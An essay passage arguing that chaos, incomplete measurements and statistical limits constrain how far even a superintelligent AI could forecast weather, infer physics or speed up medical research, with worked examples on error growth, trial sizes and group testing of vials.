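The simplified system does have the butterfly effect, so a network can forecast a system well without reproducing the way its errors grow. GraphCast's slow error growth is therefore poor evidence that the atmosphere lacks a two-week limit. In tests from only one starting date, Chen and colleagues found that four newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, also reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. More convincing evidence against the limit would be forecasts issued in advance that correctly predicted the weather on particular days three or four weeks later.

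An agent can often manage without a long forecast. Lazygraduatestudent suggests that an AI might never be able to predict accurately how the world will respond to its political moves. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how fast errors grow in political forecasts. An agent that watches the results and changes its plan every day also has less need to predict events months ahead. Some chaotic systems can also be controlled with small, repeated corrections, which physicists have used to steady chaotic lasers since the 1990s. Doing the same to the weather would require sensors and machinery on a scale that nobody has built.

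### Facts that only experiments can supply

A forecast also depends on measurements. *From observations to forecasts* (2026), from the European forecasting centre ECMWF, explains that the usual method estimates the current state of the atmosphere by combining a short forecast with observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft. The centre is now testing a model that works directly from observations. Neither method can recover a detail that no instrument recorded and that cannot be inferred from the other data.

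Scientific knowledge in general is also limited by the available evidence. Lazygraduatestudent mentions the question of whether a superintelligence could deduce the laws of physics from a single frame of a video. If two sets of laws could have produced the same frame, no amount of thought about that frame can show which is correct. A picture of a ball in mid-air, for example, is compatible with strong or weak gravity. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but their theory did not determine its mass, and they could not confirm it existed until experiments at a giant accelerator detected it in 2012.

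Statistics limits how much anyone can learn from a given amount of data. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of including even one case. The random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so making the average ten times as precise takes 100 times as much data. An AI could need fewer patients if it already knew enough biology to predict the reaction, but that knowledge would also have to come from observations.

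Intelligence can still save a lot of work. Suppose exactly one of a million vials is contaminated, and each test takes a week but can be run on a mixture of many vials. Testing the vials separately could take 999,999 tests. A clever researcher could instead number the vials in binary, which takes 20 digits, and for each digit test a mixture of all the vials with a 1 in that place. The 20 results give the contaminated vial's number. No method can guarantee success with fewer than 20 tests, because 19 yes-or-no results can distinguish only 524,288 possibilities. The researcher can run all 20 tests at once and have the answer in a week, but no amount of intelligence makes the test itself faster.

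Some experiments take years, such as finding out how many patients survive for five years after a treatment. Doctors sometimes use a quicker measure, such as the amount of virus in the blood, but they first have to show that it predicts survival. An AI could run more trials in parallel than people do and learn more from each, so it could still have a large advantage over human researchers. But waiting for results would slow the development of new medicines, especially treatments for ageing, much more than work in mathematics or software, where a computer can often check a new idea in minutes.
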